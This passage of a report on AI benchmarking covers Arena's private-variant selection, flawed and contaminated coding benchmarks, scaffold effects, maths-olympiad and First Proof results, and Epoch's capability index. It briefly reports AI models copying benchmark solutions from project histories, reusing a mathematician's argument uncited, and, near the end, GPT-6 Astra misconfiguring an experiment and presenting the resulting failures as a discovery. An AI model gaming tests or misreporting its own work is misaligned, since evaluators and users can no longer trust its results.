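Arena's figure is more plausible. If 27 equally good variants each received 1,000 votes against an equal opponent, with no ties, each rating would have a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest would be about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the highest would be about 13 points too high. A 20-point increase would raise a model's expected share of wins only from 50% to 53%, but it could move the model up several places in a crowded ranking.

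Fresh votes gradually remove the error, as Arena also pointed out. If half of a model's votes were cast after the selection, about half of the lucky gain is gone. But by then the developer may already have announced the model's launch-day rank.

Meta also had a simpler advantage than luck, because the Llama 4 version that Arena ranked was not the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters. More votes could not have corrected this, because they would still have been for the customised version.

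### Who gets the questions

Developers whose models run on Arena through their own services also receive the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. In the sample the team examined, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

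To test how much such data helps, the team trained three versions of a small model, replacing part of the usual training data with Arena data. An AI judge then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions taken from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
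| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that the test used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge rather than the live ranking. The objection is fair, and the result doesn't show that success with real voters would double. It does show that a developer can get much better at Arena's kind of question without getting better at everything.

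Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 older models in its contests, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Users' questions change over time, so a model that leaves early keeps a rating based on the earlier questions. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final order of the others.

### What Arena has changed

Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, fix part of this problem. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models at once. A developer that wants a ranking before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and records changes to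 its methods in its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Developers may still test several private variants and withdraw them, and they receive conversation data from those tests. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time, but the rules require neither. A reader who sees a new model in first place can tell whether its score is preliminary, but not how many other variants the developer tested privately before choosing it.

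Arena itself, not the companies, chooses the opponents and counts the votes. Entrants were still able to report selectively because they could see a result before deciding whether it counted, as they can in MLPerf.

### The short life of SWE-bench Verified

In coding, model developers ran the leading test themselves. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model gets a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the project's code without seeing the tests that will check its work. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers chose after reviewing 1,699. Scores on it became a standard figure in product launches.

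OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

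These percentages apply only to the difficult tasks OpenAI picked for the audit. They correspond to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added to scores. But its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months.

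OpenAI recommended a successor, Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks were too easy because their tests accepted incomplete work. Not counting those, reviewers judged roughly a quarter of the tasks unfair to the model, so a model that scored 80.3% passed some of the unfair ones too. It may have guessed well, remembered the answers or found them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

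OpenAI deserves credit for publishing two audits that undermined its own headline figures. But it had created SWE-bench Verified, competed on it, audited it and announced its retirement. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate old scores, the way researchers did with ImageNet's faulty labels.

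Ganhotra also describes the internal tests that appeared alongside the public ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test but gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe the tasks. Keeping questions private is a reasonable way to limit contamination, but when only the developer can run the test, nobody else can check the score or compare other models with it.

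### Prompts, attempts and tools

Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and get different scores. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects examples from its own work and from developers in *Why benchmarking is hard*. On coding tasks, the most important choice is often the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and lets it work in several steps.

| What changed | Model and test | Difference |
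|---|---|---|
| Wording and randomness settings | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | Scores from 74 to 80%, within chance |
| Scaffold | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Way of connecting to the model | OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3 points, according to OpenAI |
| Way of connecting to the model | MiniMax's model on tau-bench, a customer service test | 23 points, according to MiniMax |

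The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a problem it solves half the time, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 94%. A developer can also run a model several times and submit the most common answer. With two possible answers and a 60% chance of being right each time, the majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time. Both figures measure real performance, but a customer who asks only once gets the lower single-attempt accuracy.

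Leaving tasks out of a benchmark changes the denominator of the score. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of technical problems. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0%, but only 66.8% if the missing 23 counted as failures, as they would have under DARPA's 1987 rules.

More computing doesn't always raise scores. TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains*, a company newsletter, cites a study of AI agents in which greater reasoning effort lowered accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. In one comparison, a setup that cost $1,577 to run scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%. The two used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. A reader who saw only the scores would not know that one setup cost nine times as much to run.

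A service may also pass questions to more than one model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that when independent testers tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it refused some questions and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, every question went to Opus 4.8. If a strong model would score 80% on a test and a weaker one 60%, a service that sends 30% of the questions to the weaker model would score 74%. That figure is right for a customer, who gets the same mixture, but it understates what the stronger model can do.

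### Developers' figures against outside reruns

Readers can rarely check a developer's figure against anyone else's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

Developers also choose different tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, looked at 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements, 63.2% were reported by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. This leaves a buyer with few common scores to compare, though some of the variety is harmless, since a model for reading documents needs different tests from one for writing code.

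A table that lists rival models side by side may still compare scores from different test setups. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Eight developers reran the rival models under a common setup, while 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers report higher scores than outsiders get when testing the same model. Donahue (2026), in *Close, But How Close?*, matched 194 pairs of scores and found the developers' figures 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 6.6. American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly. Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores that eight developers reported for one leading model each with scores from its own runs, and found no significant difference for any of them.

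Epoch's significance test was lenient because its standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points meant it could not have flagged a gap smaller than about 4 to 6 points in a single model. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. Seven of the eight companies had published their own figure. Six of those figures were higher than Epoch's, but the largest gap was 2.8 points and the average was 1.1. On this benchmark, the leading developers exaggerated little if at all.

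GPQA Diamond is multiple choice and easy to run, which leaves less room for differences in setup. Donahue covered 15 benchmarks, so the average gap could plausibly be larger than on GPQA Diamond alone. But his study used a language model to decide which scores were comparable, and SPAR's account of the project's method, *How We Built This*, lists 27 problems found in an audit, including a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of variants. His 5-point gap is better used as a warning about companies' scores than as a correction to each of them.

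Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure. The share was only 7.2% in their broader count, which covered every model and benchmark with more than one kind of reporter, so the result depends heavily on which comparisons are included. Neither figure shows which organisations' scores were too high.

### When the outside test is too low

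The gap that Donahue calls over-reporting could also come from outsiders running models badly. Developers know which instructions their models expect, how long to let them work and which connection supports all their features. MiniMax's 23 points and the scaffold differences show that even a competent outsider can miss much of a model's ability.

Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and the personal blog gu-log reports that many models' scores jumped afterwards. The models had not changed, so the earlier scores had understated what they could do.

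Outsiders who test downloadable models through other companies' servers face further problems. Epoch found servers that cut answers short, returned nothing or ignored the setting for reasoning effort. In its experiment it counted such errors as wrong answers, though it normally fixes them before publishing a score. The problems affected new models most, and that is when readers most want an independent result.

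Some discrepancies probably don't come from developers trying to flatter their own models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) compares published scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the Multi-challenge benchmark. NVIDIA reported 58.29, while the benchmark's owner reported 45.34. NVIDIA had no obvious reason to make another company's model look good, so a difference in setup is the likelier explanation. Setup could also explain why OpenAI reported more than 25% for o3 on the mathematics test FrontierMath while Epoch measured about 10%. Business Ghana mentions a better scaffold and more computing power as possible reasons.

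An outsider could tell exaggeration from a poor rerun by repeating the test with the developer's exact settings. If the score still fell short, the developer's figure would be suspect. But developers seldom publish enough detail for this. For 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, Reuel and colleagues found none of the basic settings recorded with the developers' scores, and only 16.6% with the outsiders'.

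*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run each model twice, once with the company's preferred tools and once with a standard setup, and publish both scores at launch. DARPA's 1993 speech test had a similar pair of conditions. The standard run would let buyers compare models, and the company's run would show what each model can do when experts set it up. The auditor would still need to know how many variants the company had tried before choosing the one it submitted.

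## Have mathematics contests given a neutral measure of frontier models?

Mathematics has come close to giving outsiders a neutral measure, but only of models the public can use. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tested AI systems on unpublished research problems in June and October 2026 and had experts mark the proofs. It accepted no unreleased models. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) marked an unreleased model's answers in 2025, but its organisers couldn't check how the model had produced them.

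### How the Olympiad became a test for AI

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students. They sit two papers of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece, for a maximum of 42. They have to write full proofs, so a lucky guess at an answer earns little. For AI developers, the contest is a hidden test that someone else prepares every summer. The drawback is that marking requires experts, because a wrong proof can look convincing to anyone else.

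*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together finished one point short of a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The systems worked under easier conditions than the students. Willison noted in 2025 that people had first translated the problems for the systems, which then took longer than the contest allows.

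The trading firm XTX Markets set up the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in 2023 to reward the first openly shared model that performs at gold-medal standard. A company that keeps its model private can't win, so the prize encourages open research but doesn't show how good private models are.

### Two scores of 35

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported scoring 35 points, with five problems fully solved and no points on the sixth. That was enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 students also won, Gizmodo reports.

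DeepMind worked with the IMO, whose official committee marked its proofs. OpenAI did not enter. It ran its model on the same problems and had three former IMO medallists mark the results, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*. Former medallists can judge such proofs, so OpenAI's score may well have been right, but unlike DeepMind's, it was self-reported.

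The companies also argued about timing. The organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July, but OpenAI announced its result more than a week earlier, as *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* describes. DeepMind followed two days later. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it had waited because the IMO's board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to be applauded first, and that it now had permission to publish. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that his company had spoken to a board member before announcing. The dispute was mostly about manners, but OpenAI's timing meant that the public heard the unofficial score first.

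The organisers also could not confirm how much computing power either company had used, or whether people had helped, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Students work in a supervised hall, but nobody independent supervised the models. The graders did establish that DeepMind's proofs were correct, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said they had found most of the proofs easy to follow.

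Both companies had used unreleased models. Tomorrow's World Today reports that when researchers tried the same problems on public models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, none scored above 13. Moshkov and colleagues cite work by Huang and Yang, who reached gold-medal level by having models that were public at the time repeatedly check and revise their own proofs. Some of the 22-point gap between the private and public models therefore came from the software around the model, as it did on the coding tests.

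### Perfect scores in Shanghai

Students sat the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. The boundary for gold was 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and seven of the 666 students earned full marks. Within days, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had also earned full marks.

| Developer or tester | Score out of 42 | Who marked the answers |
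|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 | IMO |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 | IMO, according to the company |
| Huawei, 2026 | 42 | Unclear |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | 30 | IMO, according to the company |
| An investor testing four models, 2026 | 42 for each | Unclear |

Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network known in English as RedNote, gave the fullest account of the rules. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had a fixed time to answer, and could not let people intervene. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) repeats the company's statement that it had sent its solutions to the organisers for marking. The ban on human help is useful, but the company ran its own model, so outsiders have to trust that it followed the ban. First Proof's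 later tests do not require that trust. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu planned to release the model, dots-note-3.0, for anyone to download. Others could then try it on new problems.

NVIDIA also entered officially. The early reports don't establish whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic took part, and the news agency AFP said in a note carried by GMA Network that other laboratories might still announce results. Their silence in July isn't evidence that they stayed away, let alone that they did badly.

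Deedy Das, a partner at the American investment firm Menlo Ventures, tried to fill the gap. He gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Axiom Math, and to Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He wrote on LinkedIn that all four got 42 points. The result is plausible, and the test was an inexpensive way to assess systems without their makers' participation, but its reliability depends on how accurately the answers were marked.

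NVIDIA's entry shows how marking can go wrong. In the first round, its system wrote 384 attempted proofs of each problem and collected 16 AI judgements of each one. It accepted a proof only if all 16 gave full marks, and otherwise revised the most promising ones and tried again. By the deadline, the system estimated its score at about 32 points. NVIDIA later checked this with a separate panel of AI models, which also gave about 32, but the official graders gave 30.

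Nobody disputed the 28 points the system earned by solving four problems completely. The two-point discrepancy came entirely from the two problems that were hardest for the system, where the graders awarded one point each and the AI judges awarded roughly twice as much in total. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that AI judges share a blind spot, in which case adding more of them wouldn't help. Official marking was therefore most useful on the problems that separated strong systems from perfect ones.

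That separation may not last. If the reported scores are right, six systems got full marks in 2026, so the IMO can no longer rank them against each other. It could still separate them from NVIDIA's system, which cleared the gold boundary by one point.

The IMO also has a financial tie to one of the companies that use it to measure their models. OpenAI is a "Diamond sponsor" of the IMO Association and offered the 2026 gold medallists a year of its most expensive ChatGPT subscription, according to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*. There is no sign that this affected any marks, and the participating countries supply the problems. Still, the IMO could remove most of the doubt by publishing the official mark of every AI system that entered.

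### First Proof's open round

First Proof uses problems from research instead of school problems, which, however hard, have solutions that a teenager can find in an afternoon. Mathematicians often have to prove a smaller statement on the way to a larger result, and for weeks or months the proof exists only in their notes. First Proof collects such statements before publication, which makes it a blind prediction test much like CASP's.

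In February 2026 the organisers put ten of these problems online and gave everyone a week to solve them. They had no funding, set no rules on AI use, and did not grade the answers. OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February and believed at least five were right, as The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports.

Together, the AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems. But according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some solutions almost impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much of the work a mathematician had done. The round did include systems that no outsider could have tested. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models in February.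 Without formal grading or a record of human help, though, nobody could reliably measure the difference.

### The organisers take over the test

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. Under the rules in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), an entry had to be a program that called only models available to the public on 28 May. It received ten problems at once and had 24 hours to work on them, with no further instructions. First Proof could publish the program, its output and its logs.

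The problems needed protection too. Each contributor had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. Contributors promised not to discuss the problem with an AI system unless its provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies while they were involved. Another mathematician checked each human proof. A similar check could have helped speech researchers, who found mistakes in the Switchboard transcripts.

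Thirty experts then met at Harvard to mark 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each. They saw animal names instead of the systems' real names. The possible verdicts, like a journal's, were "essentially flawless", minor revisions, major revisions and rejection, and the first two counted as a pass. The organisers classed an error as minor if a referee would trust a competent colleague to fix it without checking the correction.

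OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three academic groups each entered a harness, First Proof's word for software that calls a model many times and checks its work. ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best, followed by the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), then ChatGPT on its own, then the harness from Princeton.

Even this careful procedure left the winning score slightly uncertain. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) credits ProofCouncil with six of the ten problems, while Scientific American credits it with six or seven. First Proof's later figures imply seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT. Some answers fell close to the line between minor and major revisions. ProofCouncil also produced no answer to one problem because of a technical fault.

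Cost made a larger difference than the ranking suggests. ProofCouncil used mainly the same OpenAI model that OpenAI had entered, but it spent $3,186, while running the model alone cost $117. For 27 times the money, it solved perhaps two more problems. It spent $951 on one geometry problem that no entrant solved.

The referees also found faults that are not visible from a pass mark. Three systems solved a problem about folding a strip into a Möbius band by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them reused his argument, and even his labels, without citing the paper. They passed because their mathematics was correct, but the organisers wrote that a journal would probably have rejected such work from a human author.

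The way the organisers chose problems may have affected the ranking. In April they tested candidate problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. They couldn't test the stronger ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI didn't offer it without data retention. Princeton's last place is weak evidence about Gemini. Its harness relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it faced only problems that model had already failed, and its team reported faults that spoiled part of the run.

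### The models that June left out

The rule about public models excluded Google's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was unreleased at the time. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that a public service had to test models the public could use. Abouzaid and colleagues gave a second reason: they could be sure about prompts and human involvement only if they ran the tests themselves.

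So the organisers ruled these two systems out, and their absence is no evidence of how good they are or whether their makers were willing to enter them. The rule doesn't explain why Google and Anthropic entered none of their public models, and neither company seems to have given a reason. Anthropic had given First Proof money. Both companies' public models did take part indirectly, as advisers to ProofCouncil.

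Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal tests, told Castelvecchi that he wished the three big laboratories' internal models had been tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is". His regret is reasonable, because the article's headline was that humans outperform AI at this test, and a reader could easily forget that it referred to four systems built on public models.

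### The October batch

First Proof repeated the exercise in October with ten new problems and allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. This time Anthropic entered with Siege, a set of instructions and procedures that ran on Claude Opus 5.5. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives their scores.

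| System | Who built it | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Independent team | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Independent team | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Three of these systems used the same OpenAI model and scored between four and nine, so the table can't be read as a ranking of models. The organisers had introduced negative marks for wrong answers to discourage bluffing. Siege, which scored three, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. A mathematician who has to check every proof might prefer a system that sometimes declines to one that always submits an answer. Siege's score also doesn't show what all of Anthropic's public models could do, because the company had also released Claude Fable 5.1, one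 of the models ProofCouncil used.

First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June, at much lower costs of $1,888 and $36 respectively. The fall in cost is clear, but the rise in scores is less certain because ten problems make a very short test. A system that can solve 60% of such problems will typically score about 1.5 above or below six on any ten of them, and the difference between its scores on two batches will typically vary by about 2.2, so a gain of two could be luck. It is more persuasive that each problem in October was solved by at least one system, whereas three went unsolved in June.

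Kimi K3, the only model in the test that anyone can download, did worse than bad luck could explain. Its answers cost about $2,000 in total, and every one contained major errors. Less than three months earlier, Das had reported that the same model got a perfect score on the IMO problems. Even if his marking was sound, its Olympiad score was a poor guide to how it would do in research mathematics.

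Each batch of First Proof problems becomes a static benchmark once it is published. The developers of a system called Ansatz ran it on the October problems after publication and had a second language model compare its results with the published answers. They acknowledge that this isn't a review of the proofs. To address this limit of static benchmarks, First Proof keeps writing new problems. It plans to run the next batch in January 2027, with one test for open-weight systems and another for all other systems.

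That requires money, and some of it comes from the companies being tested. DARPA, which sponsored the early speech tests, helped pay for the October batch, along with several foundations, Google's charitable arm, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' donations carry no conditions, and in June none of that money went to the organisers. Referees judged anonymous answers and First Proof published the referees' reports, so a donor would find it hard to buy a better score. A donor could more easily put pressure on the choice of rules, such as whether to admit unreleased models.

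### Checking a proof without seeing the model

Secret systems are easier to examine in mathematics than in speech or translation, because other people can check a published proof without access to the model. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of its proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

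These results show that OpenAI's model can solve important open problems, but they are much less useful for measuring how often it does so. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, published 372, and fully solved 63% of those, or roughly 6% of all the problems posed. An earlier announcement had suggested a success rate of 45%. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them, so outsiders can't judge how much guidance the model received on the others.

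*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which introduces one of the research institute Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmarks, summarises a lecture by Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA. Tao said that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures. He added that they often leave out the cost and the help that mathematicians gave, and that it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. First Proof's rules deal with the selective reporting and the undisclosed costs and help, and they reduce the uncertainty about the literature, but they also prevent it from testing the strongest models.

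CASP could accept DeepMind's private software because it assesses only whether a predicted structure is right, and lets human experts help. In mathematics, people usually want to know whether the machine did the work without an expert, and a correct proof can't show that.

First Proof could add a separate category for private models. It would send the problems to the companies for 24 hours, give their answers to the same anonymous referees, and label the results as unsupervised. Outsiders would then know how many of ten problems a company could solve with its best model and whatever human help it chose to use. This would be a looser measure than the main test, but it would give the number solved out of a known total, which the February round and OpenAI's October release did not provide in any comparable form.

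### Mathematicians object to the race

Some mathematicians object to AI companies using mathematics as a yardstick at all. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called for action on the problems AI poses for mathematical research. One of its co-authors, Michael Harris of Columbia University, told AFP that the main AI laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment (*Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, The Star, 2026).

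Critics also complain that the companies choose the wrong problems. Scientific American describes First Proof as a response to the companies' fixation on advanced mathematics as a benchmark, whether or not the results reflect what mathematicians care about. A race to solve famous problems could also distract from understanding, which is often the main reason for wanting a proof.

This is close to Koch and Peterson's criticism of benchmarks in AI research, but it doesn't make the scores wrong. A company that solves a famous problem has still shown that its model can solve it, even if mathematicians learn little from the proof. Critics of the companies' announcements don't necessarily object to testing, either. Tao, who listed the weaknesses of those announcements in his lecture, was a senior member of the UCLA team that entered First Proof in June.

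First Proof's organisers, Abouzaid and colleagues, concede that finding good conjectures and definitions matters at least as much as proving things, and that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it. They have started to assess the quality of proofs as well. In October the referees scored exposition and attribution separately from correctness. Even ProofCouncil, which got nine answers correct, received negative average marks for exposition on a third of its solutions.

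## Who tracks frontier AI now, and what does their work depend on?

First Proof tests a handful of systems every few months. People who want a running comparison of the leading models rely mostly on four organisations that run tests themselves. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index, and Artificial Analysis does the same with nine. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tests whether they can solve unfamiliar puzzles.

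None of the groups that track frontier AI runs a challenge series, because developers don't enter and there is no common deadline. A company can't easily prevent comparisons once its model is on sale, but it can withhold the model from testers before release or set terms that make a hidden test unsafe to run.

| | What it measures | Who runs the model | Who pays | What a developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
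| Epoch AI | General ability, from many benchmarks | Epoch for some tests, outsiders for the rest | Grants and commissions, some from AI companies | Unreleased models |
| Artificial Analysis | Office work, coding, science and general knowledge | Artificial Analysis | Subscribers, among others | Unreleased models |
| METR | Length of task a model can complete, mostly in software | METR | Donors | Unreleased models, or a promise not to keep the tasks |
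| ARC Prize | Solving new kinds of puzzle | ARC Prize | Donors, including AI companies | Unreleased models, or a promise not to keep the puzzles |

### How Epoch puts 41 tests on one scale

A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, because the old tests are too easy for the newer model and the new tests are too hard for the older one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used in education to compare students who took different exams. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

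The index assumes that each model has a single level of capability, *C*, and each test a single level of difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. Then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *α*, determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on the puzzle test ARC-AGI but about 35 on the machine-learning test WeirdML.

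Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A made-up example with three models and two tests shows how the links work. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not run |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
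| Model C | Not run | 73% |

Rearranging the formula gives *C* − *D* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *α*, where *p* is the score. Model A's capability therefore equals the old test's difficulty. Model B is 20 points above the old test and 10 points below the new one, and model C is 10 points above the new one. If model A is at 130, then model B is at 150, the new test at 160 and model C at 170. Model C is therefore 40 points ahead of model A, although they never took the same test.

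### When one model holds the chain together

In this example, we can compare C with A only through B. Suppose a faulty connection had cut B's score on the new test from 27% to 12%. We would then place the test's difficulty 20 points above B's level instead of 10, and C would rise to 180 even though it had answered no more questions correctly. If five models had taken both tests, the same error would have moved C by only about two points.

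Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which is sensible because scores near the ceiling are a poor measure of capability. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to seven index points, compared with less than half a point for a rise from 50% to 51%.

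Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest tests. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores are near zero, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think this made the hardest benchmarks look more difficult than they were.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which uses much the same formula but adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, too few results connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

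A model's published score can also change when the model hasn't. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an index score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. The scores probably differ because Epoch periodically updates its data and refits the whole scale. A two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

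The index also inherits the faults of the benchmarks it uses. Epoch has begun to review benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart report that in its October reviews, Epoch graded one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

Google DeepMind funded the research behind the index and employed two of the five researchers. Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes the code. This is a better safeguard than a promise of independence because a sceptic can remove a suspect benchmark and see whether DeepMind's models fall on the index.

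### Equal scores, unequal work

Models can differ greatly in ways that a single overall score doesn't show. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by three points in software engineering. Ho and colleagues had already found that Claude models tended to do better on coding, and worse on a test that used images, than their index scores predicted.

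Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was studying.

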